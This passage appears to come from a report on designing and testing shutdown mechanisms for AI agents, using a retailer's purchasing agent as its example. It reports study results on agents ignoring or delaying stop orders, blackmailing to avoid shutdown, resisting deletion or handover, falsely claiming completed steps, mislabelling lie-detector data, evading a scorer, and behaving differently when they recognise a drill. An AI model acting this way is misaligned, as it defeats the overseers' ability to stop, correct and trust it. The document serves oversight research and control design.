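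Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), who include Thornley, ran a larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop partway through, and noted what each of seven models did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature proving that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering the seven models, six wordings of the request, ten points in each recording, and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections.

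The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues also tried unsigned requests and fake requests hidden in files the agent read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
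| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance therefore seems to be uncertainty about who sent the request. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could verify. This caution is useful, because if an agent obeyed any text telling it to stop, anyone who could give it a file to read could halt it. The retailer should give its agent a way to check who sent a stop request. It should also record requests that the agent ignores, because in 77% of the failures without signatures, the agent silently kept working.

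Unclear authority does not explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures, or about 0.9% of all tests in those sessions, came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some models put the task first. When told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The true rate of defiance is probably lower than the failure rate, because in almost a fifth of the failures in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing. The results support Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view that clarity matters a great deal, but some models still carry on after a clear and verified request.

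### Preventing the stop from being ordered

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would score as fully compliant. Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested something close to this. As Thorstad describes it, a Claude 4 model could learn from a fictional company's email that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

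Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples in which it stated the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated it was a test. According to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed some willingness to take harmful actions of this kind. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

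Zhang and colleagues studied newer models in situations closer to office work. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agent acts through simulated tools. An AI model judges whether the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed, and the tool records are checked against fixed rules to determine whether that outcome happened.

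Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed this behaviour 26.4% of the time, and in 70% of those cases the needed outcome did not happen. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues identified eight pressures that might encourage resistance, and every scenario has at least seven of them set high, so these figures are not estimates of how often agents resist in ordinary use. The figures also include cases where the agent returned the decision to the person, which were counted as delay but could be reasonable behaviour. These make up 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5.

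Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst result in this study, yet it complied with about 99% of the verifiable stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, but the contrast suggests that a model's obedience to direct orders doesn't reliably predict how it behaves when someone leaves the decision to it. The retailer should therefore not ask the agent to carry out its own shutdown.

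Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when the decision required them to give up access or computing power. A buyer who wants to take away the purchasing agent's credentials should therefore revoke them at the payment and ordering services rather than ask the agent to surrender them. Making the stop happen by default also helps. When agents had to take the step themselves, those that resisted blocked the outcome in 82% of cases. When the step was already scheduled, agents resisted slightly more often but blocked the outcome in fewer than half of those cases. Some blocked it by cancelling the scheduled job, which the non-interference premise rules out.

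The premise also requires that the agent not give false evidence. In 9% of the cases of resistance, or about 2.4% of all runs, the agent claimed to have taken a step it had not taken. In another test, agents labelled transcripts to help train a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. These results are another reason to check the purchasing agent's list of unfinished orders against the services' own records.

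Much of the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation protects something other than the agent. Agents gave what would happen to them as the reason in only 37% of cases, the task in 30%, and other people in 19%. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were at least as likely to resist a cost cut that removed an ordinary tool as one that removed them.

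How to reduce resistance depends on why the agent resists. The agent blocked permanent deletion in 24% of runs and restriction in 12%. This fits poorly with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that resistance vanished even when models expected to be wiped, although the two studies used different models and tasks. When agents cited the task as their reason, it helped more to make the work less likely to fail without them. The retailer could do both by keeping the agent's memory after a stop and having staff ready to take over its orders.

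Resistance to oversight has also occurred outside such scenarios. In the July 2026 incident, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perez reports that they were also trying to evade the automated scorer that graded them, and that independent investigators thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. The agents were not responding to a shutdown order, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The incident still shows that agents may break through controls for reasons unrelated to survival.

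### What good behaviour is worth in the safety case

Under the retailer's claim, each premise can fail on at most about one stop in 600, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 are close to that limit, having failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in each of Biyani and colleagues' three collections. Qwen's 11.7% is about 70 times the limit.

But the comparison is indirect, because those tests measured whether a model ignored a request, and an agent can do that without interfering with the stop. If a buyer revokes the agent's credentials, the agent cannot place another order through those services, whether it agrees or not. The tests also blocked any commands the models issued after the request and gave them no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Compliance rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which agents refrain from interfering with a stop.

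The retailer also promised that the stop would work against anything the agent can do with its permissions. Good behaviour cannot support that claim, because the claim has to hold even when the agent behaves badly. It can only reduce how often the other safeguards have to work. If the agent tried to interfere with 1% of stops, staying within one failure in 600 would require the retailer's permissions and other controls to defeat five out of six attempts. If it tried as often as Qwen ignored verifiable requests in the command-line tasks, they would have to defeat about 69 out of 70.

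Even this calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to try to interfere when the controls are weak. An agent that interfered only after finding a gap in the controls would nearly always succeed, even if it rarely tried.

The retailer can take credit for good behaviour only if it tested the exact model it uses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of resistance, while Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same developer, had one of the highest, at 61%. If the retailer tests its agent on one model and later switches the routine orders to a cheaper one from the same family, the earlier results provide very little evidence of how the agent will behave when handling those orders.

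## Stops that do not depend on the agent's cooperation

The retailer promised that its stop would work against anything the purchasing agent can do with its permissions, so it needs stops that work whatever the model produces. Perez argues that systems operating independently of the agent should check who sent a stop command, check that the sender is allowed to give it, and carry it out.

### Commands, renewals and limits

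These stops differ most in what happens when a connection fails. An outage leaves the agent running if the stop needs a command to arrive, but halts the agent if the stop triggers when a regular signal stops arriving.

To revoke a credential, a buyer must send a command to the ordering service. If her connection is down, the credential stays valid and the agent keeps ordering. The service may also look up credentials in a separate database. If it loses contact with that database, it must either refuse every order or accept credentials it can no longer check, and the retailer should find out in advance which it does. Revoking a credential by mistake does fairly little harm. Ten minutes without ordering at peak delays 120,000 euros of orders, but staff can place most of them later.

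Halting the agent program's server also requires a command, sent to cloud provider C. The halt ends the program without relying on the program's own code. If the command does not reach C, the server keeps running, so staff need a second way to send it. A false halt does more harm than a false revocation because it can erase the program's record of unfinished orders and it stops everything else running on the same server.

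Permissions can instead be set to expire unless they are renewed. Suppose the ordering credential lasts 60 seconds, and a renewal service outside the agent program replaces it every 30 seconds until someone calls for a stop. The last credential then expires within a minute of that call, which is half the retailer's two-minute limit. The credential also expires if the agent program loses contact with the renewal service. But if the buyer loses contact with the service, her stop command never arrives and the renewals continue. The retailer could prevent this by requiring a signal from the buyers' office before each renewal, but every fault on that connection would then halt ordering.

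The length of the permission is a compromise. A ten-minute credential would remain valid through most network faults, but the agent could place 300 more orders after a call to stop. The ordering service must also check expiry against its own clock, because an agent that could change the clock could extend its own permission. Perez points out that the effectiveness of such controls depends on how renewal is decided. If the renewal service issues a new credential on every request from the program, expiry provides very little protection.

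Spending and rate limits work without a command or a renewal. The ordering service adds up the orders from the past minute and refuses any new order that would take the total over a set limit. Normal orders peak at 12,000 euros a minute, so the retailer might set the limit at 15,000. The service would then refuse a 40,000-euro order, which is a hundred times the average value. Duplicate orders of normal size could stay under the limit, but the agent could commit at most 75,000 euros in the five minutes the retailer allows for noticing and stopping a fault.

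A limit inside the ordering service keeps working when the rest of the network is down. But if two ordering services share one limit and lose contact with each other, each may allow the full 15,000 euros. A false stop is most likely on the busiest day of the year, when it costs the most. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tiered circuit breakers. These automatically slow down a particular agent or make its transactions more expensive at first, and pause all non-essential activity only if the problem is serious. Activity resumes once someone has worked out what went wrong and, if necessary, contained it.

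A watchdog timer counts down to zero unless it receives a reset signal. Reaching zero usually triggers a restart of a frozen program, but the retailer would have it shut down the server instead. The reset signal should come from a separate check, such as a comparison of recent orders with stock levels, because an agent that orders everything twice may otherwise run normally and reset the timer on schedule. The server also shuts down if the checking software crashes or loses its connection to the timer, even if the agent is working perfectly, and this causes the same loss of records as any other sudden halt.

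Some harm happens too fast for any of these stops to prevent. Perez therefore suggests delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or a message before it goes out. Suppose the ordering service held every order for five minutes before sending it to the supplier. If the retailer noticed a fault and stopped the agent within its five-minute limit, all the bad orders, worth about 60,000 euros at peak, would still be on hold and staff could cancel them. The same delay on outgoing email would give staff a chance to catch a message containing the retailer's confidential prices. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

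### Licences built into processors

All of these stops require someone to know which services or servers the agent uses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stop for chips in unknown places, where nobody can reliably send an "off" signal because the chips may be offline and physically shielded. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work as follows:

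1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block authorises uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

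That part does a simple but essential job, such as directing data left or right, so the chip's results are wrong without it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Most attacks on computer systems need to succeed only once, but to use this chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the ten thousand blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

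If the connection to the authority fails, the chips keep running until their allowances run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore contact by satellite or deliver licences on storage devices. False stops could be severe. A flawed block could prevent legitimate use of a chip, and if someone destroyed every copy of the authority's signing keys, all the chips that relied on them would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence runs at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

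This would take years to introduce because new chips have to be designed and manufactured, and replacing the old ones would take longer still. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding licences through an update to the chip's built-in software, which existing chips might support within a year. That version could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point.

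Chip licences would not help the retailer much. A licence that lasts for days cannot enforce a two-minute limit, and in Petrie's basic design it lets a chip run any model or task. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It could help stop an agent whose copies were running on stolen or hidden hardware.

### Integrity levels and proof tests

A list of stops does not show how often they work. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. Engineers assess those systems with a method set out in two international standards: IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which covers those in process plants. Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, says that the standards require robust design, verification and, in particular,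 routine proof testing.

Good design includes a fail-safe default, so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. For example, electricity may hold a valve open against a spring, and the spring closes it when the power fails. Perez notes that this is common practice but that IEC 61511 doesn't require it. The retailer's expiring credential applies the same idea. Good design also keeps the safety system separate from the equipment it shuts down, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

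The standards grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant rarely needs, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. PR electronics, an instrument maker, publishes the ranges:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
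| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The retailer claims at most one failure in 100 overall, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. It allows one failure in 600 for the effect premise (that a stop order takes effect wherever staff send it), which requires SIL 2.

A safety function that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. A proof test is a regular test meant to find such hidden failures. According to HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately:

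undetected failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure may happen at any point between two tests, so on average the stop has been broken for half the interval when a test finds it.

Suppose the retailer's stop develops 0.02 undetected failures a year, or one every 50 years on average. With yearly tests, the probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%. With monthly tests, it is 0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.08%. Testing every two months would just meet the allowance of one failure in 600.

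This assumes that each test finds every kind of failure. Suppose the monthly test finds only nine failures in ten, because staff revoke the credential but never check the 2 a.m. job, and a full test once a year finds the rest. Failures found monthly contribute 0.018 × (1/12) ÷ 2 = 0.075%, and those found yearly contribute 0.002 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.1%, so one neglected part of the stop can contribute more than all the parts that staff test regularly. The total is 0.175%, over twice the figure for a complete monthly test and slightly above the allowance.

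HSE restricts the formula to safety functions that people need at most once a year and at most twice as often as they test them. If buyers have to stop the agent every week but test the stop only monthly, they will usually discover a broken stop in a real emergency rather than in a test. For frequently used functions, the standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour.

The failure rate is also harder to estimate for the retailer than for a refinery. A refinery can use records of how often similar valves have stuck, but much of the retailer's stop is software, which does not wear out. Software usually breaks because someone changes it, for example by moving the ordering service to a new credential database. The retailer should therefore test the stop after every such change as well as once a month. Even then, establishing a failure rate this low takes many trials.

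### Two stops with a shared cause

The retailer could add a second stop instead of testing the first more often. Suppose revoking the credentials and halting the server each fail once in 100 demands, and either alone can stop the agent. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each stop's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a network outage at the retailer's office. Engineers call this fraction beta. The probability that both stops fail has two parts:

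- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate causes at the same time: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925. The shared tenth accounts for more than 90% of it. The formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) has a slightly larger second part, because when staff test both stops on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. That raises the total to about once in 900. Testing the two stops on different days would help a little but would not affect a shared cause.

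The result depends heavily on beta. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, estimates beta by scoring a system in eight categories. A system with the worst score in every category has a beta of 0.3, and one with the best score in every category has a beta of 0.001.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both stops fail |
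|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% (best scores) | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 30% (worst scores) | 1 in 330 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

The retailer would need a beta below about 16% to stay within one failure in 600, and it would probably struggle to show this. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, because companies often record failures one component at a time. A retailer with a new kind of agent has even less data, so it would do better to look for specific shared causes and remove them.

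Stops are less likely to fail together if they differ from each other. Buyers could revoke credentials over the office network and halt the server by telephoning C, with separate passwords for each. Petrie applies the same principle to chips, with several types of security block, some using different kinds of cryptography and others using none. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) warns that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them.

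A second automatic stop also causes more false stops. Suppose the retailer installs detectors that halt the agent when orders look wrong. Each detector misses one fault in 100 and raises four false alarms a year. A tenth of the misses have a shared cause.

| What halts the agent | Faults missed | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| Either of two | 1 in 925 | About 8 |
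| Both of two | About 1 in 50 | Very few |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 800 | Very few |

Stopping the agent when any two of three detectors raise an alarm misses only slightly more faults than stopping it when either of two does, and it avoids most of the false stops. Teaching material from NTNU, a Norwegian university, calls a false activation of one channel (here, one detector) a "spurious operation", which becomes a "spurious trip" only if it triggers the whole safety function. False stops stay rare only if the detectors raise their false alarms at different times, and a Christmas rush might set off all three at once.

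### When the agent can affect both stops

Common-cause arithmetic treats shared causes as accidents. An agent that can interfere with both stops is itself a shared cause, and it may act at exactly the moment when staff need them. Suppose the agent interferes on 1% of the occasions when someone calls for a stop, and that it can defeat both stops whenever it tries. The other 99% of the time, both stops still fail once in 925 demands. The total is:

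0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00108) ≈ 0.011

That is about one failure in 90, which is worse than the one in 100 for a single stop that nothing interferes with. Adding a third stop would not bring the figure below 1% if the agent could defeat that one too. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that their own layered defences provide enough protection only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

The retailer should therefore check what a single set of permissions gives access to. If the agent program can read the password for C's control panel, it might start a new server after staff shut down the first. If it can also issue new ordering credentials, it can undo a revocation. At least one stop has to rely on an account that neither the agent nor any of its helpers can use or change.

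### Random faults and adaptive agents

The proof-test formula assumes that emergencies happen at times unrelated to the condition of the stop. This holds for a valve, which is no more likely to stick when someone is about to need it. But an agent that could tell whether the stop was working might wait for it to break before causing an emergency.

At 0.02 failures a year, the stop has about a 2% chance of breaking during the year. A broken stop goes undiscovered for six months on average with yearly tests, and for about two weeks with monthly tests. Monthly testing therefore cuts the chance that the stop is broken when a random emergency occurs to a twelfth, but there is still a 2% chance that the agent will have an opportunity to act while the stop is broken. Running continuously, an agent that places 30 orders a minute could place about 600,000 in two weeks.

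Failure rates are little help in estimating the risk of deliberate interference. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the attackers moved through the plant's networks to reach its safety controllers. The attackers were people using software, not an AI agent, but the plant's operators could not have estimated the likelihood of such an attack from records of how often these controllers fail by chance.

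The fail-safe default still helped. Several controllers detected an anomaly caused by the malware's bugs, which led to the accidental shutdown that exposed it. So a default towards safety can work against an attack that its designers did not foresee, although here it worked because the attackers made a mistake. After the shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server again to collect information on how the plant had responded.

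The FBI's advice to plant operators is mostly about restricting access to the safety system. It recommends isolated networks, locked cabinets, a physical key for reprogramming the controllers, and an alarm whenever someone turns that key to the programming position. The retailer could store its shutdown code where the agent program has no permission to write, require a separate login to change it, and alert the duty buyer to every change. Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold details of the monitoring and oversight systems from agents so that the agents cannot plan around those systems. The retailer would then keep the test schedule and the detectors' thresholds out of any file or mailbox the agent can read.

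The industrial method can therefore support the effect premise, but it cannot give a probability of non-interference. Failure rates and test intervals do not measure how likely an agent is to find a flaw in its permissions that the retailer's engineers missed.

Fail-safe defaults also let an adversary halt the system by cutting the connection. A competitor could stop the retailer's ordering every afternoon by disrupting the credential renewal service, without touching the agent. After a few weeks of this, somebody at the retailer might well replace the 60-second credential with one that never expires. The list of changes that require approval and a new test should therefore include changes to the lifetime of the agent's credentials.

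## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The retailer claims that its stop will fail at most once in 100 attempts. It could test this with stop drills, in which staff repeatedly stop the purchasing agent and count the failures. A few successful drills are weak evidence, and a short calculation shows how many are needed to support the claim.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose each stop fails with probability q and the drills are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. Then n drills all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, ten drills all succeed about 90% of the time, so ten clean drills barely count against a 1% failure rate. But 299 drills all succeed less than 5% of the time:

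0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A stop that fails at least 1% of the time would pass 299 drills in a row less than once in 20 attempts. 299 drills without a failure therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the failure probability. For n drills without a failure, the bound is the q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n approximation to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients.

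*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the exact formula to a language-model system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 cases, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on cases of that kind is below about 0.5%.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
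|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| At most 1 in 600 | 1,796 | 2,761 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even a good stop can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 300 demands, a third of the rate the retailer claims, has only a 37% chance of completing 299 drills without a failure. If the retailer decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 473 drills, and the same stop has a 53% chance of passing.

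After a failure, staff will want to fix the cause and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that this can be too lenient because, although it discards the earlier successes, it also discards the failure. Any stop will eventually pass if the test is repeated often enough. Littlewood and Wright would instead count every trial so far and assume the fix made no difference. The retailer would then need 423 more clean drills, instead of 299, if the 50th drill fails, but only 193 if the 280th fails. They acknowledge that their rule does not allow for a fix that introduces a new fault.

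### What counts as one trial

Littlewood and Wright use the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A demand is a set of circumstances in which the software must shut the reactor down safely and keep it in a safe state. The same definition works for the retailer. A trial begins with a fault in a working agent that has helpers partway through orders and jobs scheduled for later. It ends when staff have confirmed that everything reached the safe state in time and stayed there. Confirming this may take until the next morning because of the 2 a.m. job.

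Revoking a credential 299 times in one afternoon would test the revocation button, but it would not count as 299 trials of the retailer's claim. Running 299 full drills at one a day would take almost ten months, and the claim covers only three months.

The retailer could test part of the claim much faster on a copy of the system. The effect premise, that a stop order works wherever staff send it, allows one failure in 600, so it needs 1,796 trials without a failure. If each trial takes ten minutes, with the scheduled jobs moved earlier, an automated test would finish in about 12.5 days.

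The premises about people are harder to test, because staff will soon guess that the emergencies are drills if they arrive every ten minutes. If the retailer manages 30 unannounced drills in three months, and each time somebody notices the fault and reaches a buyer promptly, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 10%. That is 60 times the allowance for each of those premises. The retailer cannot support these premises statistically at the level it claims, so it needs a weaker claim or automatic detection that it can test in bulk.

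The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, according to Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016). The software had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies. The target was fairly modest because the reactor also had a simple backup that used no software.

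### Are the drills independent?

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) lists reasons why successive runs of a program tend to fail together, such as data left over from the previous run, an overloaded computer, or a series of similar inputs. Testers who ignore these links will underestimate the failure rate.

Because a language model's output varies, repeating one prompt many times is a reasonable way to measure how often that prompt causes a failure, but it gives little information about other prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method, treating each response as an independent trial and extrapolating to long-term use.

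Results for agents can depend heavily on the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a cheap model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts at airline tasks. It succeeded five times out of five on 8% of the tasks, compared with the 0.2% expected if all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

In 3,000 command-line tests by Biyani and colleagues, Fable 5 complied with every verifiable stop request. If the tests were independent, this would put an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. But the tests repeated the same 50 tasks 60 times each. If the task alone determined the result, there were only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%. The right figure is somewhere in between, and finding it requires a model of how results vary within and between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) offers one that separates repeated attempts,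 tasks and scenarios.

The retailer should therefore use a new scenario for each drill where it can. It also has to decide whether to clear the agent's memory between drills. If the memory keeps notes on earlier drills, the 200th drill tests an agent that has already been through 199 stops. Clearing the memory would prevent those notes from affecting later drills, but staff would then be testing an agent without the memory it has in real use.

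*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that wrongly assuming tests are independent can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, though sometimes it hardly matters. It also finds that a system with no failures in testing can inspire less confidence than one with some, possibly because a very long run without failures may mean the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

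### Do the drills match real emergencies?

The 3/n rule applies only if each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in real use. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests without a failure, covering five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If real use has the same mix, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.1%. If the rarest kind makes up about 10% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%.

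The retailer could easily make this mistake by holding only six of its 300 drills at night. Six clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 39%. If a third of real emergencies happen at night, the bound on the stop's overall failure rate is about 13%, despite 294 clean daytime drills. The solution is to test the neglected kind more. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, another 300 tests of the rarest kind would have kept the bound to about 0.2%.

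Nobody can add tests for a trigger they don't know about. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Years of operating records may contain no example of the combination, but a new customer's data might produce it regularly.

Language models can have narrow weak points too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematics questions whose names and numbers could be varied. Changing the names made little difference, but failures clustered at a few values of certain numbers.

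*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 100,000. This could reveal a risk that a simple count of failures would miss, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing, and a trigger unlike anything in the test set might not follow it.

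The cause of an emergency can also make the agent harder to stop. A strange message from a supplier might make it order too much and open an account with another marketplace.

The worst case for this assumption is an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a drill. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed at very different rates in situations it called real and situations it called tests, which suggests this is possible. Drills would then show only how the agent behaves when it recognises a drill, so passing any number of them would put no upper bound on how often it would interfere in a real emergency.

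### Can staff recognise a failure?

The reactor tests were easy to judge because every simulated emergency should have caused a shutdown. Ladkin and Littlewood say the statistics can be used only if every failure is detected.

Agents often fail without any sign of it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent broke the airline's policy in some runs, and none of those runs produced an error message. The retailer should therefore judge its drills by the services' and suppliers' records, not by the agent program's report.

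If the checks catch only half of all failures, 299 drills that appear clean support a bound of about 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If the checks cannot catch some kind of failure, such as a purchase through an account nobody knows about, the drills provide no bound for that kind.

### Is it still the same system?

After developer A updates the model, the retailer can still count earlier trials only for parts that do not depend on the model, such as the payment service's credential check.

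Reusing the other results requires an argument that the new system is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts 80% confident that the car is reliable and 90% confident that the new area is no harder for it. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises this to 89.9%. More driving in the old area would barely raise it further, because the remaining doubt is largely about the assessor's starting beliefs.

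The retailer would similarly need a reason, beyond the models' shared developer, to believe that the new model is no more likely than the old one to interfere with a stop.

### The limits for very high reliability

One failure in 100 is a modest target. An agent that could do much more damage than the purchasing agent might need a stop that fails no more than once in a million demands, and demonstrating that would take about three million trials without a failure.

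Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined such targets for aircraft and other critical systems. They showed that if somebody with no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate watches it run for t hours without failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. The alternative is to start with strong evidence from elsewhere, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that evidence rather than the test.

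In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy should expect to wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years.

They noted an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. Stopping an agent is closer to this case than running a flight computer is. Three million ten-minute trials would take 57 years on one copy of the purchasing system but three weeks on 1,000 copies running in parallel.

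Computers have become much cheaper, which makes testing faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that confidence in a reliability claim may now depend more on whether the testing equipment and its judgements are trustworthy. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the tested copies differ from the real system in a way that matters, three million trials cannot justify near-certainty that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common belief that they had earlier set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

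Testing two stops separately and multiplying their failure rates does not solve the problem, because it assumes that they fail independently. To check directly that they fail together only once in 10,000 times, the retailer would need to test them together about 30,000 times. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could watch them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

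### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in a reliability claim that is consistent with those beliefs and the results.

In a simple version, the retailer has confidence c that the stop's design contains no fault that could make it fail, and makes no other assumption. In the worst case, if there is a fault, the failure probability is only just above 1%, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n clean trials, confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% is at least:

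c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.99ⁿ)

| Starting confidence that there is no fault | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
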